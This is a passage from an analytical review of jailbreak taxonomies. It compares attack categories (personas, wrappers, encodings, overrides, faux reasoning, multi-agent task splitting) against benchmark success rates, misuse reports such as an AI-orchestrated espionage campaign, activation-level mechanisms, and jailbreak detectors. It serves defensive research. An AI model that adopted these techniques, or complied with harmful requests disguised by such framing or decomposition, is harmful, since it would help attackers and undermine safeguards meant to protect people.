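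However, they counted a conversation as a successful jailbreak if a classifier rated both the user's and the model's messages as toxic, whatever the user intended. A user who swore at a chatbot and got an insult back could count, while a polite request for a nerve agent, presented as a chemistry lesson, might not. This probably explains part of the contrast with Shen and colleagues, who found that shared jailbreak prompts were about 1.5 times as long as other shared prompts. The study is better evidence about toxic conversations than about jailbreak techniques, because many of those conversations may not involve any technique.

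Hossain, Ahad and colleagues (2026) applied each of the 912 strategies to 125 harmful requests, producing 114,000 prompts. The dataset's 14 labels, such as phishing and malware, describe the hazard rather than the strategy. The strategies were already public in 2024, so a taxonomy that covered all 114,000 prompts would have been tested only on attacks known by then.

Competitions provide more recent attacks, though many involve prompt injection. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) lists common strategies from a competition in which people attacked AI agents. One of the most common was to override the system prompt with text disguised as new system instructions, a strategy that existing categories cover. Another, "faux reasoning", imitates the private reasoning that some models write before they answer. It would have made little sense against the chatbots of 2022, which didn't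 produce such reasoning.

Existing taxonomies can still accommodate faux reasoning. It roughly fits Giarrusso and colleagues' definition of prefix injection, which is text that the model takes for part of the conversation so far. Damianakis and Psounis compared their scheme with 27 strategies that another team had distilled from competition entries, and they classified a fake chain of thought as an imitation of the assistant's turn. Some of the other strategies were broader than the scheme's labels. For example, "Frame as simulation, game, or fictional context" corresponds to four labels.

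Requests written in verse need no new category, although they drew wide attention only after most of these taxonomies had appeared. Giarrusso and colleagues classify a verse-like example under sentence-level rewording.

A broad enough category can absorb almost any new form of attack, but it becomes less informative as it widens. If prefix injection includes both a demanded opening phrase and a page of imitation reasoning, a defender can no longer tell from the label what to look for. The share of attacks that fit no category stays small, so it doesn't reflect this loss. Reporting how much each definition has widened since the taxonomy was first published would make the loss easier to notice.

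### Classifying reported misuse

The attackers who matter most seldom post their prompts or enter competitions, so information about them comes mainly from the companies whose models they use. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known case. In mid-September 2025, the company detected a group using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into computer systems. The group, which Anthropic identifies as sponsored by the Chinese state, targeted about 30 organisations and succeeded against a handful. Claude carried out an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

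Anthropic describes how the attackers got Claude to cooperate only in general terms. Its account mentions three methods, which fit existing categories to different degrees:

| What the attackers did | Nearest categories | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed to work for legitimate security firms doing defensive tests | Benign context framing; social engineering; misrepresentation | Good |
| Used established personas | Role-play, or social engineering | Depends on whose personas they were |
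| Divided the operation into tasks that looked legitimate separately | Decomposition; fragment assembly | Poor |

The claim about security firms is like the false locksmith example, but on a larger scale. Anthropic calls it both role-play and social engineering. Under the rules set by Damianakis and Psounis, it is only social engineering, because the attackers claimed a role for themselves and didn't give one to the model. The word "personas" is similarly ambiguous, since it could mean characters for Claude or false identities for the attackers. An annotator would need to see the prompts to decide.

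The attackers' software gave separate Claude agents separate tasks, such as scanning a system or checking a password, and kept track of the overall operation itself, so no single agent needed to see the whole plan. This resembles a splitting attack, but the attackers didn't ask the model to reassemble a request from its pieces. The categories for splitting assume that the complete request exists somewhere in the prompt or conversation, and here it may have existed only in the attackers' software. An annotator reading the prompts one at a time could reasonably label many of them "no technique".

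Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. It sorts them by area of harm, such as fraud, surveillance and influence operations, so readers have to infer the techniques from the descriptions. Anthropic says it chose notable cases rather than typical ones, so they are unsuitable for estimating how common a technique is.

Some of the behaviour is easy to classify. One operator, who produced pro-Russian material for a radio station in the Central African Republic, had Claude score staff partly on political criteria. When Claude flagged the political weighting, the operator gave it a neutral name and continued, which is rewording. The same operator wanted Claude to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. When Claude refused, the operator switched to claims from anonymous sources. The operator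 may have been reframing the same request or settling for something less harmful. The refusal would have worked only in the second case, and a technique label doesn't distinguish the two.

Other cases could mislead an annotator who looks only at the text. A commercial operation that used Claude to write articles for about 70 fake news sites required replies in a fixed JSON structure so that its software could publish them automatically. A taxonomy with a category for wrappers might count these prompts as attacks on a safeguard.

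Much of the misuse involved methods other than the wording of prompts. Several groups stole API keys, the credentials that let software use a paid model, so their activity appeared to come from legitimate customers. Influence operations kept their instructions in files that they reused across hundreds of sessions. These methods can help an attacker avoid being noticed or banned, but a taxonomy of prompt techniques doesn't cover them. Perhaps it shouldn't, since a stolen key gives an attacker access to a model but doesn't explain why the model complied.

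Division of labour among agents is harder to leave out, because it affects what the model sees and therefore whether it refuses. It also seems to matter a great deal in practice. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and concluded that orchestration, rather than technical skill, now separates high-risk attackers from low-risk ones. Independent annotators could estimate how much of this group's activity fits no category if they labelled the accounts by technique, allowed "none of these" as an answer, and used the underlying prompts rather than Anthropic's summaries of each account. They would need to label whole operations as well as single prompts, because the prompts in the espionage campaign might look like routine technical requests when labelled one at a time.

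## Whether categories predict success or match mechanisms inside the model

A prompt can fit a category well even if the category is useful only for sorting prompts. A label such as "role-play" is more useful to a defender if the attacks that share it also succeed at similar rates or act on the model in similar ways. If they succeed at similar rates, testing one role-play attack would give a fair estimate for the others. If they act on the model in similar ways, a remedy for one might work on all of them.

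### Success by category in the MLCommons benchmark

In their October 2026 benchmark, Maple and colleagues report success rates by category for eight open-weight models. Three are small (Gemma 3N E4B, LFM2-24B and Qwen 2.5 7B) and five are larger (DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-OSS 120B, Kimi K2.6 and MiniMax M2.7). Role-play and templates drew unsafe responses 35.7% of the time, and wrappers 32.8%. Encoding, direct overrides and both kinds of perturbation (changes to the surface of the text) had rates between 12.0% and 14.9%.

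The overall rate under attack was 18.65%, against 11.08% for plain requests. Maple and colleagues publish resilience gaps for models and hazards but not for attack categories. If every category used the full set of 264 seed requests, its gap would be roughly:

- role-play and templates: 35.7 − 11.1 = 24.6 points
- wrappers: 32.8 − 11.1 = 21.7 points
- encoding, overrides and perturbations: 0.9 to 3.8 points

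On these figures, four of the attack categories did little better than asking plainly. The attack category also mattered more than the hazard. Under attack, the rate of unsafe responses varied by about 24 points across attack categories, but only about 8 points across the eleven hazards. The hazards differed more on plain requests, from 1.56% for violent crimes to 20.31% for sexual content.

The differences between categories may still come from particular attacks. The team dropped the only attack for content framing and deception and scored eleven attacks in seven categories. At least three categories therefore had only one attack, so each one's score reflects that attack alone. One attack also used Qwen 2.5 7B, one of the eight models tested, to write its prompts, which could have raised its category's score.

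Errors by the automated judge are a second problem. When Maple and colleagues compared the judge with human labels on 859 responses, it judged 16.4% of the unsafe responses safe and 37.9% of the safe ones unsafe. One person labelled all but 40 of the responses, so some of these errors may be that person's. The judge's error rate on safe responses must have been lower across the whole benchmark, because a rate of 37.9% would have kept the measured unsafe rate at or above 37.9%, and even role-play scored below that. The main run probably contained more plain refusals, which are easy to judge.

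If the judge's false-alarm rate depends on the kind of response, it could also distort the ranking of categories. Personas and wrappers tend to produce stories and filled-in forms, which may be harder to judge than ordinary prose:

measured rate = 0.836 × true rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate)

If two categories both had a true unsafe rate of 10%, but the judge's false-alarm rate was 5% for one and 30% for the other, their measured rates would be 12.9% and 35.4%, almost exactly the spread in the benchmark. There is no evidence that this happened, but it remains possible because Maple and colleagues give error rates only for the judge as a whole.

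Three models, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, had negative gaps, meaning they did better under attack than without it. GPT-OSS 120B had a gap of just 3.3 points. Each model's result on plain requests comes from 264 responses, so a rate near 11% has a margin of error of about 4 points either way, and a slightly negative gap could be chance. The models may also have refused some prompts because they looked like jailbreaks, and results on older models show that this happens.

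### Seventeen attacks on nine models

Those older results come from *JailbreakRadar* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The table gives the range of average success rates within each of its categories.

| How the attacker produces the prompt | Attacks | Average success rates |
|---|---|---|
| Copies a template that people wrote | 3 | 43% to 62% |
| Obfuscates the request | 4 | 16% to 63% |
| Searches by mutation or at random, from a starting template | 3 | 58% to 87% |
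| Revises the prompt using feedback | 4 | 45% to 65% |
| Trains a model to write attacks | 2 | 34% to 56% |
| Changes the sampling settings and leaves the question alone | 1 | 68% |
| No attack | – | 42% |

The success rate without an attack is high because the 160 questions include many that models answer freely. Plain questions succeeded 94% of the time in the category for undisclosed use of AI, but only 3% of the time for illegal activities.

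The ranges overlap a great deal. Category membership accounts for about 55% of the variation among the seventeen averages, while random groups of the same sizes would account for 31% on average. The categories therefore seem to provide some information about success, though with so few attacks the difference could be due to chance. The averages also aren't fully comparable, because five of the attacks were tested only on the five open models.

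Success depended heavily on the model. AIM, a well-known template with an amoral persona, succeeded on every question with DeepSeek-V3 and on none with Llama 3 or Llama 3.1. Yet both Llama models answered 39% of the same questions when Chu and colleagues asked them without the template. The template made these models refuse questions they would otherwise have answered, a resilience gap of −39 points. Chu and colleagues infer that the models' safeguards react to the template itself.

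By contrast, an encoding attack that combined Base64 with demands about the answer's opening and style succeeded 13% of the time on Vicuna 7B and 78% on DeepSeek-V3, which would make sense if small models can't decode Base64. A single success rate for "personas" or "encoding" therefore averages over models where the same attack nearly always works and others where it almost never does.

Attacks that use feedback succeeded most consistently across models, with no success rate below 40% on any model. These attacks needn't share any wording or strategy, and their consistency probably comes from the attacker adjusting each prompt to the model under attack. A category based on how prompts are produced predicted consistency better than categories based on what prompts contain.

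### Success rates in the Sapienza challenge

The Sapienza challenge had only one target, which removes the differences between models. Giarrusso and colleagues report these success rates:

| Label | Successful conversations | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic attacks (outside the seven families) | 12 of 51 | 23.5% |
| Context manipulation, which they call data poisoning | 34 of 198 | 17.2% |
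| Impersonation and fictional scenarios | 105 of 696 | 15.1% |
| Persuasion | 36 of 250 | 14.4% |
| Cognitive overload and attention misalignment | 38 of 289 | 13.1% |
| Goal-conflicting attacks | 74 of 624 | 11.9% |
| Privilege escalation | 11 of 100 | 11.0% |
| Encoding and obfuscation | 13 of 139 | 9.4% |
| No technique | 7 of 110 | 6.4% |

The seven families differ less than the ranking suggests. If they all had the same underlying success rate, differences at least this large would still appear about one time in four. That estimate treats every labelled conversation as independent, which overstates the evidence for a real difference. The gap between using some technique (14.2%) and using none (6.4%) is harder to explain by chance. For these students, using a technique at all seems to have mattered more than which family it came from.

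Success rates varied more between techniques within a family than between families. Context manipulation ranks first largely because of gradual escalation. When students used escalation and no other technique, they succeeded in 12 of 36 conversations (33%). They succeeded in 22 of the family's other 162 conversations (13.6%), the same rate as in the whole challenge. Prefix injection had a success rate of 31.1%, while its family averaged 11.9%.

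The mix of tasks also affects the ranking. Students succeeded 48% of the time when they tried to make the model break an arbitrary restriction, far more often than on the other tasks. If they used one family more on that task, it would look more effective even if it worked no better than the others on any given task.

### Where the rankings agree

The three studies define their categories differently, so the table matches them only approximately.

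| Kind of attack | Maple and colleagues | Giarrusso and colleagues | Chu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona | 35.7% (with other templates) | 15.1% (with fiction) | 62% (AIM) |
| Claimed permission or override | 12.0% to 14.9% | 11.0% and 11.9% | 43% (two developer-mode templates) |
| Encoding | 12.0% to 14.9% | 9.4% (with other obfuscation) | 16% (Base64) |
| Wrapper | 32.8% | Counted under encoding | Not tested separately |
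| Plain request | 11.1% | 6.4% | 42% |

The absolute rates aren't comparable across columns, but the rankings partly agree. Personas beat both overrides and encoding in all three columns. Encoding ranks at or near the bottom in each, and in Chu and colleagues' tests Base64 did much worse than asking directly. Overrides and claims of special permission added little in the MLCommons benchmark and almost nothing on average in JailbreakRadar.

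Even this agreement is weak, because personas have no advantage on Llama 3. Encoding may also rank low as much because the models fail to decode the prompts as because they refuse them.

How successful wrappers appear can depend on where a taxonomy draws its boundaries. Giarrusso and colleagues put wrappers, which hide instructions in JSON or code comments, in their encoding family, which had the lowest success rate of the seven families. The MLCommons benchmark gives wrappers their own category, which came second. A tester using Giarrusso and colleagues' ranking might therefore give wrappers low priority, while one using the MLCommons ranking would test them early.

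### Probes that predict success

Success rates don't show how an attack works. Two attacks could each succeed 15% of the time for unrelated reasons, so some researchers look for causes in the model's activations.

Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests and collected 10,800 attempts. They ran these on five open-weight models with between 3 and 8 billion parameters, and an automatic grader judged which attempts succeeded. For each prompt, they recorded the activations at the last token, before the model had written anything. They then trained probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's activations, to predict success. The simplest kind calculates a weighted sum:

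predicted probability of success = sigmoid(w·h + b)

Here h is the list of activations, training sets w and b, and the sigmoid function converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. Kirch and colleagues also trained small neural networks, which can detect patterns that a weighted sum can't.

Half of the examples were successes, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. On new prompts made with methods from the training data, the probes were right more than 80% of the time for three of the models and at least 70% for the other two. The team then took the ten most successful methods, left each out of training in turn, and tested the probes on the omitted method. Average accuracy ranged from 41% to 79%, depending on the model and the type of probe. The highest figures were all for Ministral 8B, which Kirch and colleagues describe as lacking safety fine-tuning. On the other four models,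 no type of probe averaged more than 64%.

Kirch and colleagues conclude that different attacks exploit different features of a prompt. If so, one remedy may not cover every technique. But their experiment doesn't directly test families, because they left out individual methods and similar ones could remain in the training data. Training a probe on everything except persona attacks, then testing it on those, would show whether their success depends on something specific to that family.

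The probes may also have learned a shortcut. On Ministral, the median method succeeded 26% of the time and the best more than 90%, so a probe could predict well just by identifying the method and applying its usual success rate. This shortcut would not help with an unfamiliar method, even if all the methods worked through the same mechanism.

Accuracy is also hard to interpret here. Each held-out test seems to have used all the prompts from one method, so successes may not have made up half of them. If a method succeeded on 35% of its prompts and the probe predicted success for every one, the probe's accuracy would be 35%. It might still have scored the successful prompts higher than the failures. In that case, it had learned something that transferred, and only its cut-off for predicting success was wrong.

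A further experiment suggests that the probes did find something general. Kirch and colleagues used them to alter the models' activations on 100 harmful requests that contained no jailbreak. With the neural-network probe, average compliance rose from 21% to 41% when they pushed the activations towards jailbreak success, and fell to about 5% when they pushed the other way. What the probe had learned from jailbreaks therefore also affected ordinary refusals. They accept that there may be universal features their probes can't detect.

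### Directions shared between attacks

Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, found much more in common between attacks. They tested 25 jailbreak types on four models: two versions of Vicuna, Qwen1.5 14B and MPT 7B. For each type that worked well, they compared the same requests with and without the jailbreak:

jailbreak vector = mean activation with the jailbreak − mean activation without it

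They then reran attacks that had succeeded, subtracting one of these vectors from the activations as the model ran. Each vector stopped most attacks of every type, whereas a vector taken from one type should have stopped only that type if each worked in its own way. Average success fell from 100% to between 0% and 14%, depending on the model and the vector. Subtracting a random vector of the same length left 57% to 71% of the attacks working, and some of its apparent effect came from garbled answers. The results held for both competing objectives and mismatched generalisation, and even a vector taken from machine-found gibberish blocked attacks written in plain English.

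This is strong evidence that the attacks share a remedy, but weaker evidence that they share a mechanism. Every vector starts from the activations for plain harmful requests, which the models refuse. Subtracting any of the vectors pushes the activations back towards that starting point, so two attacks could change the activations in quite different ways and still fail after the subtraction.

The same reasoning applies to the similarity between vectors, which Ball and colleagues measured with cosine similarity (1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for unrelated ones). Most pairs scored between 0.4 and 0.6, but two vectors could score that high just because both start from the average activation for plain requests. Suppose the average activations for plain requests, personas and misspellings were all equally far from one another, like the corners of an equilateral triangle. The vectors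 from plain requests to the other two would then be 60 degrees apart, with a cosine of 0.5, even if personas and misspellings had nothing in common except that neither was a plain request.

The activations also formed clear clusters by jailbreak type. In the Vicuna models, some related types were close together, much as they would be in a taxonomy based on wording. But one jailbreak that told the model to start its reply with set words clustered with evil personas. Most taxonomies would separate the two, but the set words were in the voice of a gloating villain, so the cluster may reflect tone. The gibberish suffixes also formed a cluster, although each string was different and a reader can't tell what strategy they use. This gives some support for treating them as a category.

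Ball and colleagues also tested whether jailbreaks commonly work by weakening the model's internal signal that a request is harmful. Most of the effective jailbreaks did weaken this signal by the end of the prompt, but the size of the drop didn't track how often they succeeded. An evil-confidant persona seemed to weaken it relatively little in Qwen and still succeeded 97% of the time. The study also left out multi-turn attacks, Base64 and a simple letter-substitution cipher, and these may be the most likely to work differently.

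### The refusal feature

Yu, Do and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, make a stronger claim, that attacks have a universal mechanism. They build on earlier work by Arditi and colleagues, who found that a single direction in the activations largely controls whether a model refuses. Yu and colleagues calculate this direction, the refusal feature, from 500 harmful and 500 harmless instructions:

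refusal feature = mean activation on harmful requests − mean activation on harmless requests

Researchers tested four kinds of attack on Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B: machine-found suffixes, prompts that another model had repeatedly rewritten, prompts from an evolutionary search, and templates written by people. For the attacks that succeeded, they compared the model's activations with those for the plain request. All four kinds had shifted the activations against the refusal feature, much more than chance would explain.

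The team then restored the feature. In an invented example, plain harmful requests average 8 along this direction and harmless ones average 1. If an attack lowered a harmful request to 2, the team would set it back to 8 and leave the rest of the activations unchanged. Restoring the feature sharply reduced the success of all four attacks on all three models, without making the models' writing worse.

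This test is more specific than subtracting a jailbreak vector. If an attack had left the refusal feature at its usual level, restoring that level would have changed little, and the attack would still have worked. So the evidence that these attacks depend on weakening the feature is fairly good. But four attacks are a small sample for a universal claim, and none of them was a cipher or an escalating conversation.

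### Whether the findings can be reconciled

The studies probably disagree because they compared different things. Yu and colleagues, like Ball and colleagues, compared successful attacks with plain requests, while Kirch and colleagues compared successful attacks with failed ones. If nearly every attack weakens the refusal feature to some extent, the weakening will stand out when attacks are compared with plain requests, but it will be much less help in telling successful attacks from failed ones. The choice of models doesn't explain the disagreement, because Kirch and colleagues and Yu and colleagues both tested Gemma 7B.

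*Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) compares jailbreaks with harmless prompts and finds that the activations of eight models separate the two. This could help detect attacks, but a detector can recognise a DAN prompt just as easily when the model will refuse it.

The findings are compatible if attacks reach a common result, a weaker tendency to refuse, by different routes. *HARC* (2026) supports this by measuring harmfulness and refusal as two separate directions. While the model read the prompt, three attacks affected them in three ways:

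| Attack | Harmfulness signal | Refusal signal |
|---|---|---|
| DAN | Intact | Suppressed |
| PAIR, in which another model keeps rewriting the prompt | Suppressed | Active |
| CodeAttack, which presents the request as code | Suppressed | Suppressed |

With DAN and PAIR, both signals returned strongly once the model was answering, but by then it had already begun to comply.

The result for PAIR seems to contradict Yu and colleagues, who found that PAIR weakened refusal, but the two studies may only be using different terms. The "refusal feature" in Yu and colleagues' study is the difference between harmful and harmless requests, so it may be closer to what *HARC* calls harmfulness, which PAIR suppressed in both studies.

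These patterns fit Wei and colleagues' two causes quite well. With DAN, the model represents the prompt as harmful but doesn't refuse, as expected when competing objectives outweigh refusal. With CodeAttack, the model represents the prompt as harmless, which suggests that its safety training didn't cover that form of input. But Ball and colleagues suggest that mismatched generalisation could also leave the harmfulness signal intact and fail to trigger a refusal. If so, mismatched generalisation is consistent with both patterns, and measuring the signals can't confirm it. PAIR is even harder to place because it can produce many kinds of prompt, so its pattern may be an average over several techniques.

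Categories seem to predict whether an attack will transfer between models. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, applied 33 attack strategies to 313 harmful requests on 20 open-weight models. They also measured how similarly each pair of models represented harmless prompts. Strong attacks on one model tended to work on another, and no pair of very similar models showed weak transfer. The team then trained some models to imitate others' harmless answers. This made each pair more alike, and attacks transferred better between them.

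A later version of the study, *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, adds that persona attacks transferred far more often than ciphers. It suggests that attacks in natural language exploit representations that models share, while ciphers depend on quirks of each model. A simpler possibility is that many of the 20 models, the smallest of which has half a billion parameters, couldn't read the ciphers. Either way, a company that finds a working persona attack on one of its models has good reason to try it on the others immediately, whereas for a cipher it should first check which of them can decode it.

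## Whether knowing the categories helps against new attacks

Persona attacks often transfer between models, so a company that finds one knows what to try on its other models. But this only helps with a technique the company has already seen. Knowing the categories would be much more useful if it also helped against attacks that nobody has catalogued. The claim that it does is one of three about taxonomies, and each needs its own experiment.

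| Claim | Experiment it needs | What can spoil the result |
|---|---|---|
| A taxonomy helps a detector recognise known techniques | Run the same detector with and without the taxonomy, on attacks and on harmless prompts that resemble them | The detector becomes more suspicious of everything |
| A taxonomy helps testers cover a defence evenly | Test filters technique by technique, and check whether this finds weaknesses that a pile of popular prompts misses | Some techniques get far more prompts than others |
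| A taxonomy helps against an unfamiliar family | Train a detector on every family but one, then test it on the held-out family at a fixed false-alarm rate | Close relatives of the held-out family stay in the training data |

A good result in the third experiment would show that a detector can recognize attacks from an unfamiliar family, but not that the taxonomy helped. To test that, researchers would have to train two detectors on equal numbers of attacks, one on attacks drawn evenly from the known families and the other on whichever attacks were most common, and compare them on the same held-out family.

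### Recognising an attack

Giarrusso and colleagues showed GPT-5 the users' messages from 91 successful Sapienza conversations and asked it to name the jailbreak technique, or to answer "benign" if it saw none. Adding the taxonomy to the instructions raised the detection rate from 65.9% to 78.0%.

| | Detected with the taxonomy | Missed with the taxonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Detected without it | 58 | 2 |
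| Missed without it | 13 | 18 |

If the taxonomy had no effect, the 15 conversations in which GPT-5 changed its answer should have split about evenly. A split as uneven as 13 to 2 would happen by chance less than 1% of the time, assuming the conversations were independent. So the taxonomy very probably changed GPT-5's answers.

It is less clear that GPT-5 got better at telling attacks from ordinary requests. All 91 conversations were attacks, so a model that called everything a jailbreak would have scored 100%. A long list of tricks could make any story, deadline or odd spelling look suspicious. If 100 of every 100,000 conversations were attacks and the taxonomy also raised the false-alarm rate by one percentage point, GPT-5 would catch 12 more attacks and wrongly flag about 1,000 more harmless conversations.

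Adding harmless conversations with personas, deadlines and code would show how often GPT-5 mistakes them for attacks. A third set of instructions that only told GPT-5 to be more suspicious would show how much of the gain depends on the taxonomy itself.

The gain was largest, at 29.4 points, on the task in which students tried to make the model state falsehoods. These requests can look innocent, and the taxonomy lists planting false facts as an attack, so it may have helped GPT-5 by defining what the researchers count as a jailbreak. That could help a company enforce its own policy, but it is different from recognising a technique. GPT-5 missed about three-quarters of the annotators' family labels even when given the taxonomy.

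### Testing filters technique by technique

*BELLS-O* uses a taxonomy to test 33 systems that screen prompts or replies. Some are specialised guardrails, and others are general models, such as GPT-5.4, instructed to classify texts as harmful or harmless. For the jailbreak tests, the team rewrote 720 plain requests, 100 of them harmless, using thirteen techniques in three groups. Six techniques obfuscate the text, for example with encodings or ASCII art (pictures made of typed characters). Five are psychological, such as personas and claimed authority. The last two hide the request among harmless questions.

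The prompts are spread unevenly across the techniques. Psychological attacks took the most resources to generate, so the five psychological techniques share one set of 720 prompts, while each of the other eight techniques has its own set. Obfuscation makes up about 66% of the prompts and the psychological group 11%, although more than half of the Sapienza conversations used impersonation or fiction. A filter that handles disguised text well could get a good overall score on this dataset and still be weak against personas.

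The published rates average this set with three others. The false alarms come from harmless requests in jailbreak-style wrapping.

| System | Type | Attacks detected | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lakera Guard | Specialised | 95.3% | 81.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | General | 90.5% | 15.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | General | 86.4% | 12.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | General | 77.7% | 14.4% |
| Ministral 14B | General | 68.3% | 9.7% |

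Lakera Guard caught the most attacks, but it flagged nearly as large a share of the harmless prompts, so it seems to react mostly to the jailbreak wrapper. Other specialised detectors have the same problem to a lesser degree. Their median false-alarm rate was 50.4%, against 14.2% for the general models. Whether all these alarms are mistakes depends on the detector's purpose. *BELLS-O* treats a harmless request in a jailbreak wrapper as harmless, but a company that wants to know about every attempt to get round its safeguards might want such requests flagged.

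Testing by technique found a weakness that an overall average would have hidden. The median system detected only 11.6% of the ASCII art attacks, and 17 of 19 systems caught fewer than half. The two exceptions also flagged most of the harmless ASCII art. A collection of popular forum prompts would probably contain too little ASCII art to reveal this weakness. The benchmark doesn't show how much it matters, because it doesn't check whether any model can read the picture and answer the hidden request.

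The team also found that a filter tested on machine-written prompts can seem to recognise harmful requests when it is partly recognising the style of the model that wrote them. A small Mistral model scored about 97% in an early run of the team's content-moderation test, whose synthetic prompts came from another Mistral model. After the team paraphrased those prompts, the score fell to 94%, while other systems' scores hardly moved. The same effect could inflate scores on a held-out test if one model writes both the training attacks and the held-out ones.

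### Leaving one technique out

In *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*, Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned BERT, a small language model that predates chatbots, to separate jailbreaks from other prompts. The prompts had been shared online, and most came from the collection by Shen and colleagues. The detector caught 98.3% of jailbreaks when its training data included every type. The researchers then removed one type at a time from the training data and tested the detector on the missing type.

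| Type left out of training | Share caught |
|---|---|
| Character role-play | 96% |
| Superior model | 100% |
| Sudo mode | 100% |
| Simulated jailbreaking | 96% |
| Ethical appeal | 92% |

These rates are high, but the held-out types weren't very new to the detector. Superior model, sudo mode and simulated jailbreaking all belong to the family of claimed permission, so removing one left the two most similar types in the training data. Hawkins and colleagues also labelled most of the jailbreaks with classifiers that were only a little over 80% accurate, so some prompts of the "missing" type probably stayed in the training data.

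The jailbreak prompts also share a vocabulary, with "OpenAI", "DAN" and "ethical" among the most common keywords. A detector that relied on such words could catch a new type of prompt from the same forums but miss a request encoded in Base64. The study left out non-English prompts and strings of random characters, which would have been harder tests.

Ethical appeal, the type least like the others, had the highest miss rate. Hawkins and colleagues conclude that the more distinctive a strategy is, the less likely the detector is to catch it. This is plausible, but five types are weak evidence for a general rule.

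Results can look even better when all the attacks have the same aim. In *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026), a detector trained on three families of attack caught an average of 99.98% of attacks from the fourth, with no false alarms. All four families try to extract the system prompt. The detector could learn to recognize that aim regardless of how the attacker asks, but jailbreaks as a whole have no common aim.

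Detectors do much worse when the whole dataset changes. *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) reports results for detectors trained on one collection and tested on another. A conventional classifier wrongly flagged an average of 47% of harmless prompts and missed 17% of attacks. The paper's own method flagged 33% and missed 26%. Collections differ in topic, wording and labelling as well as technique, so these figures can't isolate the effect of an unfamiliar attack family. But they give a reason to doubt that a detector that catches 92% of attacks of a held-out type would do as well on prompts from another source.

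Piet and colleagues tested both gradual and sudden change. Their fixed detector missed more and more jailbreaks during 2023, but weekly retraining almost eliminated the problem. With false alarms held at 0.1%, the retrained detector caught 99.7% of jailbreaks and the fixed one caught 95.8%. Each week the detector labelled the new prompts and the team retrained it on those labels, which worked at least as well as using human labels.

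This works only if new attacks resemble old ones closely enough for last week's detector to label them correctly. The dataset makes this more likely, because 3,000 of its roughly 3,900 jailbreaks are samples from 76 templates, chosen according to their popularity on a website, so the same templates recur with different harmful requests in them.

The detector failed when the attacks changed abruptly, and training on older jailbreaks seems to have helped it very little. Piet and colleagues tested it on two methods absent from its training data, GCG and AutoDAN, which search automatically for text that makes a model comply. It caught 12% of the GCG prompts and 9% of the AutoDAN prompts. Further retraining on its own labels would probably not have helped, since it would have labelled most of these attacks harmless.

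### Learning from the first few examples

Categories look more useful once the defender has an example of a new attack. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, studied this with six strategies, including ciphers, many-example prompts and gradual escalation. They gave each defence a few successful attacks per strategy. A language model summarised each example's strategy and wrote variations on the example for other harmful requests, about 1,000 per strategy. The best defence, a guardrail fine-tuned on these variations, cut the success rate of further attacks of the same kind by a factor of more than 240 after one example of each strategy.

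On unseen variants of the attacks, the success rate fell by a factor of more than 15. For example, the guardrail was trained on attacks that used a Caesar cipher or ASCII codes, then tested on Morse code. Most taxonomies would put all three under "encoding", so the result is evidence that training on some attacks in a category can help against others in the same category. It doesn't show that training on ciphers helps against personas, because the guardrail had already seen an example of every strategy in the test. On the original attacks, simple text-matching rules did nearly as well as fine-tuning, but they did much worse on the variants, so the type of defence matters as well as the category.

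The experiment used models from 2023 and 2024 and assumed that somebody would notice the first successful attack. A more recent system has to detect such attacks itself. Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, describe a guardrail in commercial use at the security company Sangfor, where two of them work. When the company's staff confirm a new jailbreak technique, they write a description and collect at least 30 examples. A language model turns these into rules for rewriting text, then applies the rules to ordinary harmful requests from ten hazard categories.

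This is a good practical use of the distinction between technique and hazard. If the 30 examples all concern fraud, the guardrail can still learn to recognize the same technique in requests about weapons. The system also rewrites harmless requests using the technique, so that the guardrail doesn't learn to block requests for their form alone. Each round produces about 4,000 training examples and takes 16 to 24 hours, with about two hours of human work. The old manual process took 40 to 90 hours. In two months the system handled 14 of 15 new threats without people having to take over.

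Attacks can be "new" in several senses, though. Three of the threats that Ming and colleagues describe in detail are jailbreak techniques. One of these is role-play, which people were already using against ChatGPT in 2022, so it was a gap in this guardrail's training rather than a new technique. A taxonomy could have revealed that gap in advance. A list of techniques doesn't help with three other threats, which were kinds of harmful content that the guardrail didn't cover, such as help with gambling, written in ordinary language.

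Defenders can also try to find new attacks before others do. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models*, trained one model to find new jailbreak strategies and another to resist them. The attacker started with ideas that GPT-4o had extracted from a large set of jailbreak papers, so the method drew on known strategies. In its first round, the attacker succeeded 73% of the time against one model with existing defences. Repeated training of the defender cut that rate to 7%. This is a large improvement against this particular attacker, but a human who works differently could still find an attack that it never tried.

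### Noticing that an attack is new

Known categories have one more possible use. If a defender can describe every known kind of attack well enough, an attack that matches none of the descriptions stands out. Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, turn this into a statistical test. A "source" here is one attack method used on one model. For each known source, they calculate how unusual a new prompt's activations would be if the prompt came from that source. The answer is a p-value, which is small when few known examples are as unusual as the new one. The evidence against a source is −log p, averaged over the last ten prompts, and what counts is the source that fits best:

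evidence of a new source = the smallest average of −log p across all known sources

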